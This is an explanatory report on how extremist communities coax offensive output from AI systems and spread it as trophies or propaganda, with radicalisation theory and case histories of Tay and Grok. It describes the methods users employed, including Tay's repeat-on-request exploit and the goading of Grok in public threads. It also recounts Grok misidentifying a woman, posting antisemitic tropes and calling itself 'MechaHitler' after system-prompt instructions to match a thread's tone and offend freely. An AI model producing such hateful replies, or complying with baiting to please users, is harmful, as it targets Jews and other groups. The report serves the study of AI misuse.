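# How extremist online communities collect and use offensive AI outputs

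## How a model output becomes a trophy or propaganda

Some extremist online communities try to make AI systems produce racist, antisemitic, sexual or violent material. Their members send many requests, then save and share the results that shock or amuse them most. Their targets have included Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016, and Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, in 2025. Users of the forum 4chan have also held informal contests to defeat the safeguards on image generators.

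Extremist communities share offensive AI outputs mainly as trophies or propaganda. An output is a trophy when people share it mainly to prove that someone got the model to produce it. It is propaganda when they share it to persuade, recruit, entertain or intimidate, whether or not anyone knows that a model made it.

### The communities

*AI or Aryan Ideals?* (Dean, 2025) traces white supremacists' use of the internet from the website Stormfront in 1996 to the messaging app Telegram and then generative AI. Many of the habits described here come from chan boards, which are anonymous, lightly moderated image forums. The best known, 4chan, opened in 2003 for fans of Japanese animation, and its /pol/ ("politically incorrect") section has long been a far-right meeting place. Most posters there use no lasting name and threads soon disappear, a design that *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous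 Spaces* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2025) links to a lack of accountability and a fast turnover of content.

Chan boards also rely on memes, which are images, phrases or clips that people copy, alter and pass on. *AI Extremism* (Baele and Brace, 2024) links this to a technical rule that an original contribution must include an image. Because users prize new variations on familiar images, the rule has multiplied hateful memes. Image generators suit these boards well because they can produce such variations.

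Far-right users also gather on Gab, a social network with loose rules; in Telegram channels, where one operator broadcasts to many subscribers; and in circles on X, where a post can reach people who would never visit a chan board. These venues differ widely in how much they answer to outsiders. X now sends quarterly reports on its handling of suspected hate and terror content to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, which announced the arrangement in October (Ofcom, 2026). When Ofcom renewed its demand that 4chan pay a £520,000 fine, the site's lawyer replied with an AI-generated hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

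VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), a comparative study by Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky, covers four categories: the far right, Salafi-jihadists, violent misogynists, and networks that celebrate violence with little or no political programme. The Salafi-jihadists include online supporters of Islamic State. The violent misogynists include incels, men who call themselves involuntarily celibate and blame women for it.

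Those nihilistic networks look like extremists but mostly have other aims. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Beyond Extremism* (2026) describes the Com, a loose set of online groups that engage in cybercrime, extortion and increasingly violence. The group 764, whose members coerce children into sexual acts and self-harm, grew out of the Com. Police in 28 countries arrested more than 200 people in connection with it between 2020 and 2025. The True Crime Community is closer to a fan club, whose members venerate mass killers of any ideology. Swastikas circulate in all these places, usually because the symbol looks evil. The FBI classes such groups together as "nihilistic violent extremists". Lawfare, a publication on national security law, explains that one label covers such varied conduct because the members do grave harm and mix in the same online spaces.

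Ordinary trolls want a reaction and need not believe their own jokes. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Emerging Extremism Related Threats in the UK* (2025) defines extremism as advocating political and social change on the belief that one identity group is superior to another and should dominate it. This distinction is much easier to apply to ideas than to individuals. The institute's *Terror without ideology* found that adherents rarely fit purely into either ideological or nihilistic violence, and that some members of extremist groups are there for companionship. A hateful picture on /pol/ could come from a committed neo-Nazi or a bored teenager, and the picture alone seldom shows which.

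### How a model makes an output, and what a safeguard does

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to estimate how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. To answer a user, the program calculates these probabilities, picks a piece partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats. The operator usually also gives the chatbot a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before any user writes to it.

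To train many image generators, developers add random speckle to captioned pictures and adjust the model until it can remove the speckle. To make a new picture, the model starts with only speckle and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description, so the result depends on both the description and the starting speckle.

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from producing or publishing harmful material. GovAI's survey *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) covers weapons and cyberattacks, but the safeguards it lists can also be used against offensive content. Developers can filter harmful material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor requests and outputs, restrict who has access, and test the system before release.

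Safeguards sometimes fail, so repeated attempts improve the odds of getting an offensive output. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1% and 300 attempts, that is about 95%. This is only a rough guide, since real attempts are not independent. Users learn from their failures, and developers repair weaknesses. Still, even if safeguards block 99% of attempts, a group that keeps trying for an afternoon is likely to get a screenshot.

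### Three ways to reach a model

Where the model runs matters a good deal. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can refuse a request, block an output, close an account, and fix a weakness for all users at once. An offensive output from a hosted model therefore takes some effort to get, may be impossible to get a week later, and is linked to a named company.

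An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run privately and alter. Nobody else sees the requests, and the user can remove the developer's safeguards. According to Baele and Brace, Palisade Research removed them from Meta's language model Llama 2 in 2023, with further training that cost almost nothing. Further training can also teach a model a community's slang. In 2022 an engineer and YouTuber trained a language model on a large archive of /pol/ posts and had a bot publish its output on the board. Baele and Brace report that the regulars could not understand why their forum had suddenly become so popular.

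A platform-integrated chatbot answers in public on a social network, as Grok does on X. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains how this makes sexualised fakes of real people easier to make and spread. The maker of such a fake used to have to find a capable tool, obtain photographs of the target, generate the image in private, and publish it somewhere else. Each step took time or skill, and there was a gap between making the image and spreading it. On X, a user could reply to a photograph with a request, and the chatbot's answer was already a public post.

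Public chatbot accounts also suit trophy hunters. A post from the chatbot's own account is much harder to dismiss as a forgery than a screenshot of a private chat, at least until the operator deletes the post.

### From request to reuse

The practice has four stages: eliciting, selecting, circulating and reusing. In an invented example, a regular on a chan board where users despise cyclists asks a hosted image generator for a children's film poster in which grinning cyclists let the air out of an ambulance's tyres. The operator forbids pictures that accuse cyclists of crimes, so the first requests fail. The user keeps rewording and repeating the request, and after sixty attempts has five pictures.

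The user then chooses one of the five pictures. In two of them the cyclists have too many legs, and in two more the ambulance looks like a delivery van, so the user keeps the fifth and does not mention the other four or the 55 refusals. The board's users then make a second selection by replying to the few images they like and ignoring the rest.

The selection effect is the distortion that arises when people see only the most striking of many results. Someone who sees only the fifth picture will overestimate how readily the generator makes such images, and probably also how much of the board they make up.

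A collection can differ sharply from the stream of posts it came from. *AnimalFarm* (2026), a test of how image models handle hateful scenes, gathered 792 images that users had posted on /pol/ in the first half of March 2026 and kept 35. A reader who saw only those 35 would get a distorted idea of the other 757. The selection criteria were narrow and excluded memes whose hatred lies mainly in the text, so the proportion kept doesn't show how hateful the board is or how many of the images came from a model.

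The cyclist picture begins to circulate when the user posts it beside a screenshot of the generator's page. Others repost it on X and Telegram. Gaba and De Cristofaro looked for this kind of sharing between April and July 2024. They collected more than 800 images from an X account known for /pol/ material and over 100 from /pol/ threads tagged "memetic warfare general", where users swap AI images and advice on making them. Image-matching software found similar pictures in both places. This is consistent with AI images passing between the board and X, but a match does not show which way a picture travelled or how many people saw it.

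Reusing the picture means putting it to a new purpose. One person crops out the generator's page and adds a caption about a real road accident. Another turns the picture into a short video, and a third uses it as the icon of a Telegram channel. By then, hardly anyone who sees it knows that it took sixty attempts to generate.

The order changes when a chatbot is built into a social platform. Its replies are public as soon as it generates them, so users elicit and circulate an output in one step, and only afterwards select which of the chatbot's posts to spread further.

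### What gives each use its value

An offensive output is valuable as a trophy when a well-known company tried to prevent it and the user got it anyway. The cyclist picture would have almost no value as a trophy if it had come from an open-weight model without safeguards. This creates a dilemma for developers, because stronger safeguards make successes rarer but may also make each one more prestigious.

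Propaganda is valuable for its effect on an audience, so the cyclist picture works equally well as propaganda whichever model made it. Propaganda doesn't have to deceive anyone, either. After the Dublin riots of November 2023, far-right accounts shared obviously artificial AI images of muscular Irishmen and Irish flags, which Baele and Brace interpret as an attempt to raise morale and glamorise the rioters. Being known to use AI can still harm a propagandist. A preacher whose followers expect religious authority has more to lose from exposure than an anonymous meme-maker, which is one reason Baele and Brace expect some groups to use AI more than others.

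Plenty of propaganda was never a trophy. VOX-Pol reports that jihadist supporters mostly avoid gore in their AI images and favour lions, horses and masked fighters. Safeguards that look for offensive content will miss a picture of a lion, because its meaning comes from the hymn or slogan that supporters put with it. In 2024, Baele and Brace similarly noticed that images flattering the in-group were more common across extremist groups than images attacking outsiders, because the mainstream generators blocked overt hatred.

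The cyclist poster went from trophy to propaganda when somebody cropped it out of the screenshot. It can become a trophy again if a newspaper traces it to the generator and the company apologises, which would give the board better proof than the screenshot that the generator made it.

### The harms in question

Six harms could follow from all this, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- Harm to the people whom an output depicts or names. A sexualised fake of a real woman can injure her without changing anyone's opinions, so the evidence has to come from victims and from counts of who the targets are.
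- Intimidation of targeted groups. Here the question is whether Jews, Muslims, Black people or others see the material, and whether they feel less safe or withdraw from public life as a result.
- Normalisation, meaning that audiences come to treat hatred or murder as ordinary. VOX-Pol found AI images of far-right terrorists in cute or banal scenes, some with many thousands of engagements on platforms such as TikTok, and argues that they desensitise viewers. Engagement shows that people reacted to the images, which is some way short of showing that their attitudes changed.
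- Recruitment. *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting it held beside the UN General Assembly, warns that AI-made propaganda can lead to radicalisation and recruitment. To test that, one would need people who joined a group and some record of what moved them.
- Violence. Radicalisation can mean movement towards extremist beliefs, towards violent action, or both, and many people who take up the beliefs never act. Evidence that a meme persuades is therefore not yet evidence that it kills.
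- Damage to the developer's reputation. This one falls on a company, and for a trophy hunter it may be the whole point. It is also the harm that the company's own staff will notice first.

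## Theory: how memes are thought to radicalise people

Extremism researchers had theories about how hateful memes might radicalise people well before AI could make the images. This rough account combines ideas from different researchers. People are less likely to reject a hateful claim when it is presented as a joke, and seeing it repeatedly makes it feel ordinary. Visitors become members as they learn the in-jokes. Members then compete to be more extreme than one another, and the community honours past killers as the people who went furthest.

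Much of the research on memes and radicalisation comes from chan boards. *Memes, Radicalisation, and the Promotion of Violence on Chan Sites* (Crawford, Keen and Suarez-Tangil, 2021) draws on 135,000 images collected from 17 boards on ten chan sites between March and June 2020. The researchers also read the boards as ordinary visitors would. They ranked the images twice, by how often each appeared overall and by how many sites it appeared on. The rankings show which images users liked to repost, but not how the images affected anyone, because the researchers did not follow or question the people who saw them.

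### The proposed mechanisms

Humour makes a hateful claim deniable. *Humor, Ridicule, and the Far Right* (McSwiney and Sengul, 2024) studies 34 short web cartoons by One Nation, an Australian populist party, and argues that the jokes soften exclusionary ideas. An article from the University of Oslo describes one such joke, in which Josh Frydenberg, a Jewish politician who was then Australia's treasurer, plays the greedy banker in a game of Monopoly. If someone points out the old slander about Jews and money, the party can answer that a treasurer is the obvious choice for banker. Viewers who share the prejudice still enjoy the joke, which may look harmless to everyone else.

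On chan sites the jokes are much cruder, and the cartoon style serves as the excuse. Crawford and colleagues describe a drawing in which a cartoon frog murders a caricatured Jewish man. Anyone who reacts with horror is mocked for taking a cartoon frog seriously, which discourages objections and helps the picture keep circulating. The most popular images overall used this kind of humour. Those that spread across the most sites were more often long blocks of text, and 12 of the top 20 referred to antisemitic conspiracy theories. The researchers suggest that people who move from 4chan to smaller sites may meet increasingly open hatred. That would fit the idea that jokes draw people into extremism, though the study did not observe anyone making the move.

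The book chapter *Harmful Visual Humour on Far-Right Social Media* (2026) extends the argument to generative AI, which it treats as one of four forms of harmful visual humour, alongside reactionary memes, gendered humour and visual disinformation. It describes how far-right users "launder" ideological messages through jokes. It uses case studies and illustrative examples, which can show that people use AI pictures this way but not how well it works. AI may also give users another excuse, since they can say that the machine made the picture.

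Repetition is thought to work more slowly. Askanius, Filiou and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday Extremism & Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "everyday extremism" for extremist narratives that appear in familiar, ordinary-looking places so often that people stop noticing them. Drawing on earlier work in psychology and media studies, Crawford and colleagues argue that repeated exposure to dehumanising memes may wear down the moral revulsion that normally keeps people from harming others. In their own counts, only five of the 200 most popular images showed a violent scene, although one photograph of an apparently murdered Black man appeared 150 times. If repetition matters, mild images probably matter more than gory ones because users repost them more.

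In-jokes mark who belongs. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), a research network, notes in *Extremist Chan Culture* (2024) that chan users build a strong group identity out of slang and in-jokes despite being anonymous. In *Internet memes as contested cultural capital*, Nissenbaum and Shifman (2017) studied how this happens on /b/, 4chan's board for random topics. They collected 840 threads by copying the board's front page several times a day during two periods in 2011. They then searched the threads for the word "meme" and the board's insult for newcomers, and picked out 228 comments about memes from the results.

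Nissenbaum and Shifman's explanation borrows from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who used "cultural capital" for the knowledge and taste that give a person standing in a group. Users of /b/ have no profiles or reputations, so they show membership by using memes correctly. Users attacked people who put the wrong characters in a cat meme, borrowed slang from the rival site Reddit, or tried to push a new meme. They told offenders to leave or to keep quiet until they had learned. They also demanded original content and complained about reposts, so a good meme had to be new as well as follow the rules. In one thread, some users praised a meme for its originality, while others accused its poster of trying too hard or complained that they'd had the same thread the day before. Nissenbaum and Shifman think these quarrels unite the board's users by keeping their attention on what they share.

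The board they studied was crude rather than extremist, and because they searched for an insult, they were bound to find quarrels. Applying their findings to radicalisation requires assuming that where the jokes are racist, a newcomer has to learn racist jokes to be accepted, and comes to associate them with being liked. This is plausible, and Crawford and colleagues make a version of the argument, but a person can also learn a group's jokes without believing them.

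In some far-right circles, according to research that Crawford and colleagues review, people gain status by sharing explicit "shock memes". This competition tends to escalate because people get used to shocking pictures, so they have to go further to stand out. It can also spread from pictures to violence. Before killing two people in Halle, Germany, in October 2019, a gunman posted documents that included a list of "achievements", as in a video game, for killing various kinds of people. In *Countering Violent Extremism*, a talk to a security conference, Kriner (2025) described networks whose core members press the lower ranks to livestream or record violence as proof.

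Chan users treat past attackers as the heroes of such a contest and call them "saints". During the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, users shared one picture more than 100 times. It showed a paramilitary figure decorated with references to two earlier attacks, and one user added that it was the perfect time for the next saint. Three of the images that had spread to the most chan sites were stills from the Christchurch mosque attacker's livestream, retouched to look better. A lonely reader is thought to learn from all this that an attack would bring him an audience. Kriner describes a non-political version of the same pattern, in which young people copy the diaries, imagery and symbols of the Columbine school shooters and fixate on casualty numbers.

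### Why a meme could change opinions and not actions

Even if the jokes and the repetition convince a young man that mass murder is admirable, he still hasn't acted on that belief. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, argue that radical opinion and radical action are separate and have different causes. They picture the two as separate pyramids, each with most people at the bottom.

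| Level | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feel a personal duty to take up violence | Commit illegal acts against civilians |
| Third | Think violence for the cause is justified | Commit other illegal acts for the cause |
| Second | Believe in the cause but do not justify violence | Take legal political action |
| Base | Do not care about the cause | Do nothing |

People can skip levels in either pyramid, on the way up or down, and their place in one doesn't determine their place in the other. In polls that McCauley and Moskalenko cite, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain thought that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified. They project that to about 50,000 adults in each country. Perhaps hundreds of people in either country had taken part in jihadist action. If the number was 500, then even if all of them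 were among the 50,000, 99% of those who approved of such violence never took part.

Opinions can still matter. Suppose 450 of those 500 came from the 50,000 people who approved of such bombings, and the other 50 from the remaining 950,000 Muslim adults. Those who approved would then be about 170 times as likely to act as the rest, but 99% of them would still do nothing. The figure does show that opinion is a very poor guide to which individuals will act.

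People can also take part in violence without holding radical beliefs. McCauley and Moskalenko list other causes, including love for a friend who is already involved, the wish for status, escape from personal troubles, and a gradual slide from small acts to large ones. They also review Bartlett, Birdwell and King's comparison of 58 terrorists with 28 non-violent radicals. The two groups shared much, including distrust of government and anger about foreign policy. The terrorists had often been exposed to peer pressure, a culture of violence, and a code of honour in which violence earned status.

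The proposed mechanisms therefore seem to act on different pyramids. Deniable humour and repetition mostly affect opinion, while contests and hero worship affect action because they offer status to people who act. A man who laughs at racist memes for ten years may move up the opinion pyramid without ever acting on his views. A teenager may move up the action pyramid with hardly any political beliefs because he wants strangers to make memes about him.

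The model is difficult to apply here for two reasons. McCauley and Moskalenko based their review on research into jihadists and left out work on the far right. They also admit that lone attackers are a problem for the model when outrage at an injustice appears to drive them straight from opinion to action. This matters for chan boards because the gunmen who posted on them in 2019 attacked alone. But many lone attackers resemble school shooters, with depression, weak social ties and little to lose, and status and escape may explain their attacks more than ideas do.

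McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) restate the model in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* and call for more attention to what people believe the public thinks, since this belief can encourage or discourage violence. A board full of pictures endorsing violence, all of which one person could make with an image generator, might persuade a would-be attacker that thousands of people support him, even if the pictures have changed nobody's mind.

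### The sceptics

In *Determining the Role of the Internet in Violent Extremism and Terrorism*, Conway (2017) reported that nobody had yet proved a connection between consuming violent extremist content online and either adopting the ideology or turning to violence. Conway sets out the sceptics' arguments but does not fully endorse them. Sceptics argue that most online extremists are dabblers, some of whom work off the urge to act by posting, while others are showing off and never meant what they posted. They also argue that the same content leaves nearly everyone else unmoved, including the researchers and journalists who look at it for years.

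It is also unclear whether extremist material radicalises people or attracts those who are already radical. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that people involved in at least seven of ten attacks planned in the UK had read *Inspire*, an al-Qaeda magazine. But they may have read it because they were already planning attacks. Similarly, antisemites presumably seek out antisemitic memes, so attackers' phones would be full of them even if the memes had no effect.

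Offline life also seems to matter a great deal. Whittaker (2021), in *Online Radicalisation*, concludes that terrorists use the internet heavily but that, with some exceptions, it has not replaced face-to-face contact, local networks and existing predispositions. In a longer study with the same title, Herath and Whittaker sorted 231 Islamic State terrorists into four kinds of pathway. People in one group had strong networks both online and offline, and most of them plotted with others.

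Research on people convicted of extremist offences in England and Wales is consistent with this. According to a summary by Russell Webster, who writes about criminal justice, assessors judged those who had radicalised mainly online to be the least attached to a group or cause, and the least willing and able to carry out violence. Most cases involved some offline influence. However, British courts can convict people just for possessing or sharing terrorist material, so the online group may seem less dangerous partly because it includes many people whose offence was downloading such material.

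One reply is that the contrast between online content and social contact is out of date. Conway points out that people on social media talk to one another about the material, so the internet can still play a role in radicalisation if radicalisation is a social process. On a chan board, users have social contact through teasing, quarrels and dares. The trade magazine Professional Security reports that the proportion of convicted extremists who radicalised online has risen since 2005, while the proportion who radicalised mainly offline has fallen. Some of that rise must reflect how much more of life now happens online.

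A meme that has no effect on most viewers could still push a small number towards violence. If it did so for one viewer in 100,000, an experiment with a few thousand volunteers would almost certainly not detect the effect, but an audience of ten million would include 100 such people. An experiment's inability to detect such an effect is not evidence that the effect exists.

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that a picture can turn a contented stranger into a terrorist. Their case is weaker for people already involved in extremism. Conway notes that even those who doubt that content starts the process of radicalisation tend to accept that it can strengthen the resolve of someone already sympathetic. If so, it is not very reassuring that committed people seek the material out, because they are the closest to acting.

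### What the theories imply for AI outputs

Image generators have made memes faster and cheaper to produce, and *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026) calls the supply "virtually limitless". Whether this makes hateful memes more or less powerful depends on which mechanism of radicalisation matters.

If memes earn status because they are scarce and take skill to make, they should earn less when AI makes them easy to produce. A clever new variation used to show that its maker had put in time and knew the board. Once any visitor can generate fifty variations in a few minutes, an attractive picture shows very little about its maker. Regulars should start to call AI images lazy and save their praise for handmade work or for jokes that only a regular would think of. Polished, generic pictures should lose the most status, because knowledge of the board will still be scarce. If regulars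 kept rewarding generic AI pictures as warmly as before, long after everyone could make them, that would count against this prediction.

New Socialist's opinion essay *AI* gives some reason for doubt. It describes the right's visual culture as almost entirely AI "slop" and says the right loves it. But several of its examples come from politicians and parties, who aren't competing for standing on an anonymous board. The essay is better evidence that people will happily share pictures nobody admires.

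People may also find taking part rewarding in itself. The visual scholar Roland Meyer, in a column that DIZH, a Swiss digital research initiative, introduced in 2026, calls AI "slopaganda" participatory because so many people, by no means all of them political actors, make and spread it. Such participation predates AI slopaganda. In 2020, chan users shared a cartoon that personified the coronavirus and held a blank sign, on which anyone could write a slogan, and some wrote Nazi ones. Making pictures easier to generate could lower the status of each one but still draw in more people.

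If volume and repetition matter, AI should increase the danger by making pictures easier to produce, provided that more pictures lead to more viewing and more viewing changes attitudes. More pictures may not lead to more viewing, because on 4chan new pictures push out old ones, and a user who looks at 200 pictures in an evening will still look at 200. AI increases exposure only if it raises the hateful share of those 200 or brings hateful pictures into feeds that had none. The prediction would be doubtful if that share stayed flat while production rose sharply, or if people who saw far more of the material became no more accepting of it. Experiments can test the effect on attitudes, at least over short periods.

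The scarcity and repetition theories could both be right, because they concern different audiences. Regulars on a board might come to despise AI memes while everyone else gets used to them. The repetition theory suggests that the most dangerous outputs are mild enough to get past safeguards.

If extremist users care most about defeating an opponent, an AI system's safeguards can give them a reason to collect its outputs. *'It's Over! White People are Finished'* (Bowes, 2024) describes how, in February 2024, Google's Gemini repeatedly depicted people of colour where users expected white people. A writer for a satirical website proposed a "new game" on X of trying to get Gemini to produce a picture of a white man. Users of /pol/ joined in and posted their failed attempts, which they presented as proof of a Jewish plot against white people. Google publicly apologised for some of the pictures.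 An output didn't have to be hateful to serve as a trophy, since a refusal or a clumsy correction would be enough if it made the company look biased or foolish.

If this theory is right, trophy hunters should try much harder when a company announces a new restriction, and lose interest once anyone can get the forbidden output. The theory would look wrong if people boasted just as much about pictures from open-weight models without safeguards, or if they quietly switched to an easier tool after each new restriction. One /pol/ user in the Gemini thread argued that the bias made open-source AI necessary, which sounds as if that user cared more about getting the pictures than about fighting the restrictions.

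The theory about celebrating attackers concerns a much smaller audience of would-be attackers, who can use AI to see the kind of flattering pictures that fans would make of them. If such pictures help motivate attacks, some attackers should turn out to have collected or made them, or to have written about expecting them. If investigators instead find people who were obsessed with earlier killers but took no interest in AI pictures of them, the pictures probably do little to motivate attacks.

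Sceptics would expect AI outputs to reach mainly people who were already looking for such material, and violence to still depend on personal ties, means and opportunity. The best evidence against this view would be dated records of people who had no earlier interest and no extremist friends, came across the material by accident, and only then began to radicalise.

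## Case histories: Tay in 2016 and Grok in 2025

Tay and Grok are the best-known cases of a chatbot posting Nazi material in public. Both times, far-right users prompted offensive replies, saved them and celebrated. /pol/ users set out to corrupt Tay from the start, but Grok posted its most notorious remark about a surname in answer to an ordinary question, and the far right joined in afterwards. Both cases also reinforce a far-right belief that chatbots praise Hitler because they have worked out the truth.

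### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter (now X) and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016. According to Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016), Microsoft gave it the persona of a young American woman who used slang, told jokes and took sides. Its technology came from XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot with 20 million registered users, mainly on Chinese social networks. Microsoft built Tay from anonymised public data and lines by comedians, and intended it to learn more language from the people who talked to it. The company's precautions included prepared replies on a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold (New America, *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, 2019).

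Tay posted its first tweet at 8:14 in the morning. According to *Tay AI*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, somebody told /pol/ about Tay at around 2 pm Eastern time. Users almost immediately began posting screenshots of their chats with it, and the thread grew to 315 replies. Many of their messages to Tay used the board's stock material, including the slogan "Hitler did nothing wrong."

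For nearly six hours they made little progress. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), which reviewed the threads that week, describes users trolling more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how Tay worked. Then a Twitter user discovered by accident that Tay would repeat any sentence on request. Five minutes later, someone had posted instructions on /pol/, with an example showing that they worked.

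BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows how much easier it was to have Tay repeat an offensive remark than to provoke one. When one user tried to provoke an antisemitic remark, Tay replied that it did not comment on such issues. The user then asked it to repeat one, and it did. Tay also had a game in which it circled a face in a photograph and added a caption, which users exploited by sending it pictures of Hitler. Users of 8chan, a forum similar to 4chan, joined in.

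Microsoft deleted offensive tweets through the day and took Tay offline around midnight, about 16 hours after launch. A week later it switched the account back on by mistake. Tay sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, mostly telling people they were too fast and should take a rest, and Microsoft shut it down again.

Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and admitted a "critical oversight" in preparing for it. A blogger complained that Lee never acknowledged Tay's repeating feature, and thought ordinary quality checks should have caught it before launch.

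The activity on /pol/ that afternoon was only partly coordinated. Users were mostly showing off to one another without much of a plan, but they shared a working method within minutes, and they needed no further coordination.

### How much of it users dictated

Nobody knows what share of Tay's offensive tweets repeated text that users had dictated. Published totals range from about 93,000 to 96,000 tweets, or roughly 100 a minute for 16 hours, but they cover everything Tay sent and don't count offensive or dictated tweets separately.

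Users dictated many of Tay's worst outputs, according to BuzzFeed News. *Exploring Possibility Space* at first claimed that the dictated sentences had also entered Tay's learning system and resurfaced later in other conversations, but withdrew the claim after a search for examples found none.

Tay generated some of its offensive replies itself. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. When another asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied, "Ricky Gervais learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism." IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) treats the Gervais reply as evidence that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. The blog instead treats it as an ordinary garbled sentence, built from text in which Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism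 often appear together. That seems the better explanation, since the trolls had spent the day teaching Tay to admire Hitler and the sentence isn't favourable to him.

It is also hard to tell which of Tay's replies were repeated and which were generated. Neff and Nagy report that Tay could store recorded conversations, search them and rank possible answers, so a reply that nobody dictated could still be a sentence somebody had once written. An anonymous commenter on the blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it a search engine.

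Another problem is that trolls supplied much of the surviving record. Business Insider reported that users had dictated only some of the offensive tweets, but the blog's author noticed that the pictures in its article seemed to come from the trolls' own posts. Cropping out the request to repeat a sentence would have made a dictated tweet look like Tay's own opinion. The usual story that the internet taught a chatbot to be a Nazi in a day is therefore based on weak evidence. Users certainly got Tay to post Nazi slogans, but it is much less clear whether it learned anything from them.

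### Grok, July 2025

Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. In the weeks before the incident, Musk thought it was too left-wing. It had replied to one user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". On 21 June he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. Czopek (2025) found in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the replies included the claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that second-hand smoke isn't real.

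On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over that weekend, the company added instructions to Grok's system prompt, including one to treat the media's subjective viewpoints as biased and another not to avoid politically incorrect claims if good evidence supported them.

Just after floods killed children at a Christian summer camp in Texas, an X account in the name of Cindy Steinberg celebrated their deaths and called them "future fascists". The account was a fake set up purely to cause outrage, according to The New York Times (2025). There is no sign that its creator was targeting Grok.

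The trouble with Grok started in an unrelated thread on Tuesday 8 July. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update* describes how one user posted a screenshot of a woman reacting to a sexist comment about female soldiers, and another asked Grok, "Who is this lady?" Grok named her as Steinberg and said of her surname, "Every damn time". Wired's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) explains that neo-Nazis have long used that phrase to harass Jews online. The phrase implies that a Jew is behind every outrage. Grok had also misidentified the woman. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* traced what looks like the same video to TikTok in 2021, and the Steinberg account appeared to have nothing to do with her.

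When users asked what the surname remark meant, Grok called it a "cheeky nod" to a meme about Jewish surnames among left-wing activists, in a reply quoted by CBS News. By then the far right had noticed. Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, wrote on X, "Incredible things are happening." Under Torba's post, a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", meaning Jews, and Grok answered Hitler, "no question".

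After that, people competed to get more such replies from Grok. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and others got it to write violent sexual stories. Gizmodo reproduced a far-right user's post asking for more "Steinberg-like" examples; the post had 24,600 views by then. Grok also began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*.

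That evening xAI announced that it was deleting the posts and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok could publish it. It also removed the published instruction about political incorrectness and froze Grok's account on X. KEYT, a California television station, reported that people could still use the chatbot in private.

On 21 July, fourteen senators and two members of the House of Representatives wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). They did not name the trope or give a source for the number. The figure is believable. In Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025), Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council put Grok's uses of "every damn time" in the hundreds. But without the total number of replies Grok posted in that hour, nobody can calculate what share contained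 the trope, and some of the replies that did must have gone to users who were asking for it.

### Competing explanations for Grok's posts

On 9 July Musk blamed users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". That explanation fits the Hitler answer well, since the question had already described Jews as a problem and asked for somebody to deal with them, but it doesn't fit the surname remark, which followed a neutral question about a stranger. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* also cited observations that some antisemitic comments had appeared without clear prompting.

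Journalists mostly blamed the published instruction about political incorrectness. On 12 July, xAI blamed different ones. As The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported, the company held the system prompt responsible and not the underlying model. An outdated set of instructions had slipped in and stayed active for 16 hours. The software developer Simon Willison copied out the key passage on his blog (Willison (2025) is the handiest record of it). To find the cause, xAI ran "ablations", which means removing parts of a system to see which removal changes its behaviour. It identified three instructions:

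- be blunt, and do not be afraid to offend politically correct people;
- understand the tone, context and language of a post, and reflect them in the reply;
- reply like a human and keep it engaging, without repeating what the post already contains.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values and to match earlier posts in a thread, however unpleasant they were. This would have made Grok easy for trolls to exploit. In a thread full of neo-Nazis, every hateful post became part of the tone that Grok had instructions to match. Grok's reply then joined the thread, where the next user could build on it.

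This explanation is again weakest on how the episode began. The thread about the woman in the video was sexist, but nothing in Mediaite's description of it concerns Jews, so there was no antisemitic tone for Grok to reflect. Grok may have been drawing on other people's replies to the Steinberg account, where the surname joke was probably already circulating, but this is a guess.

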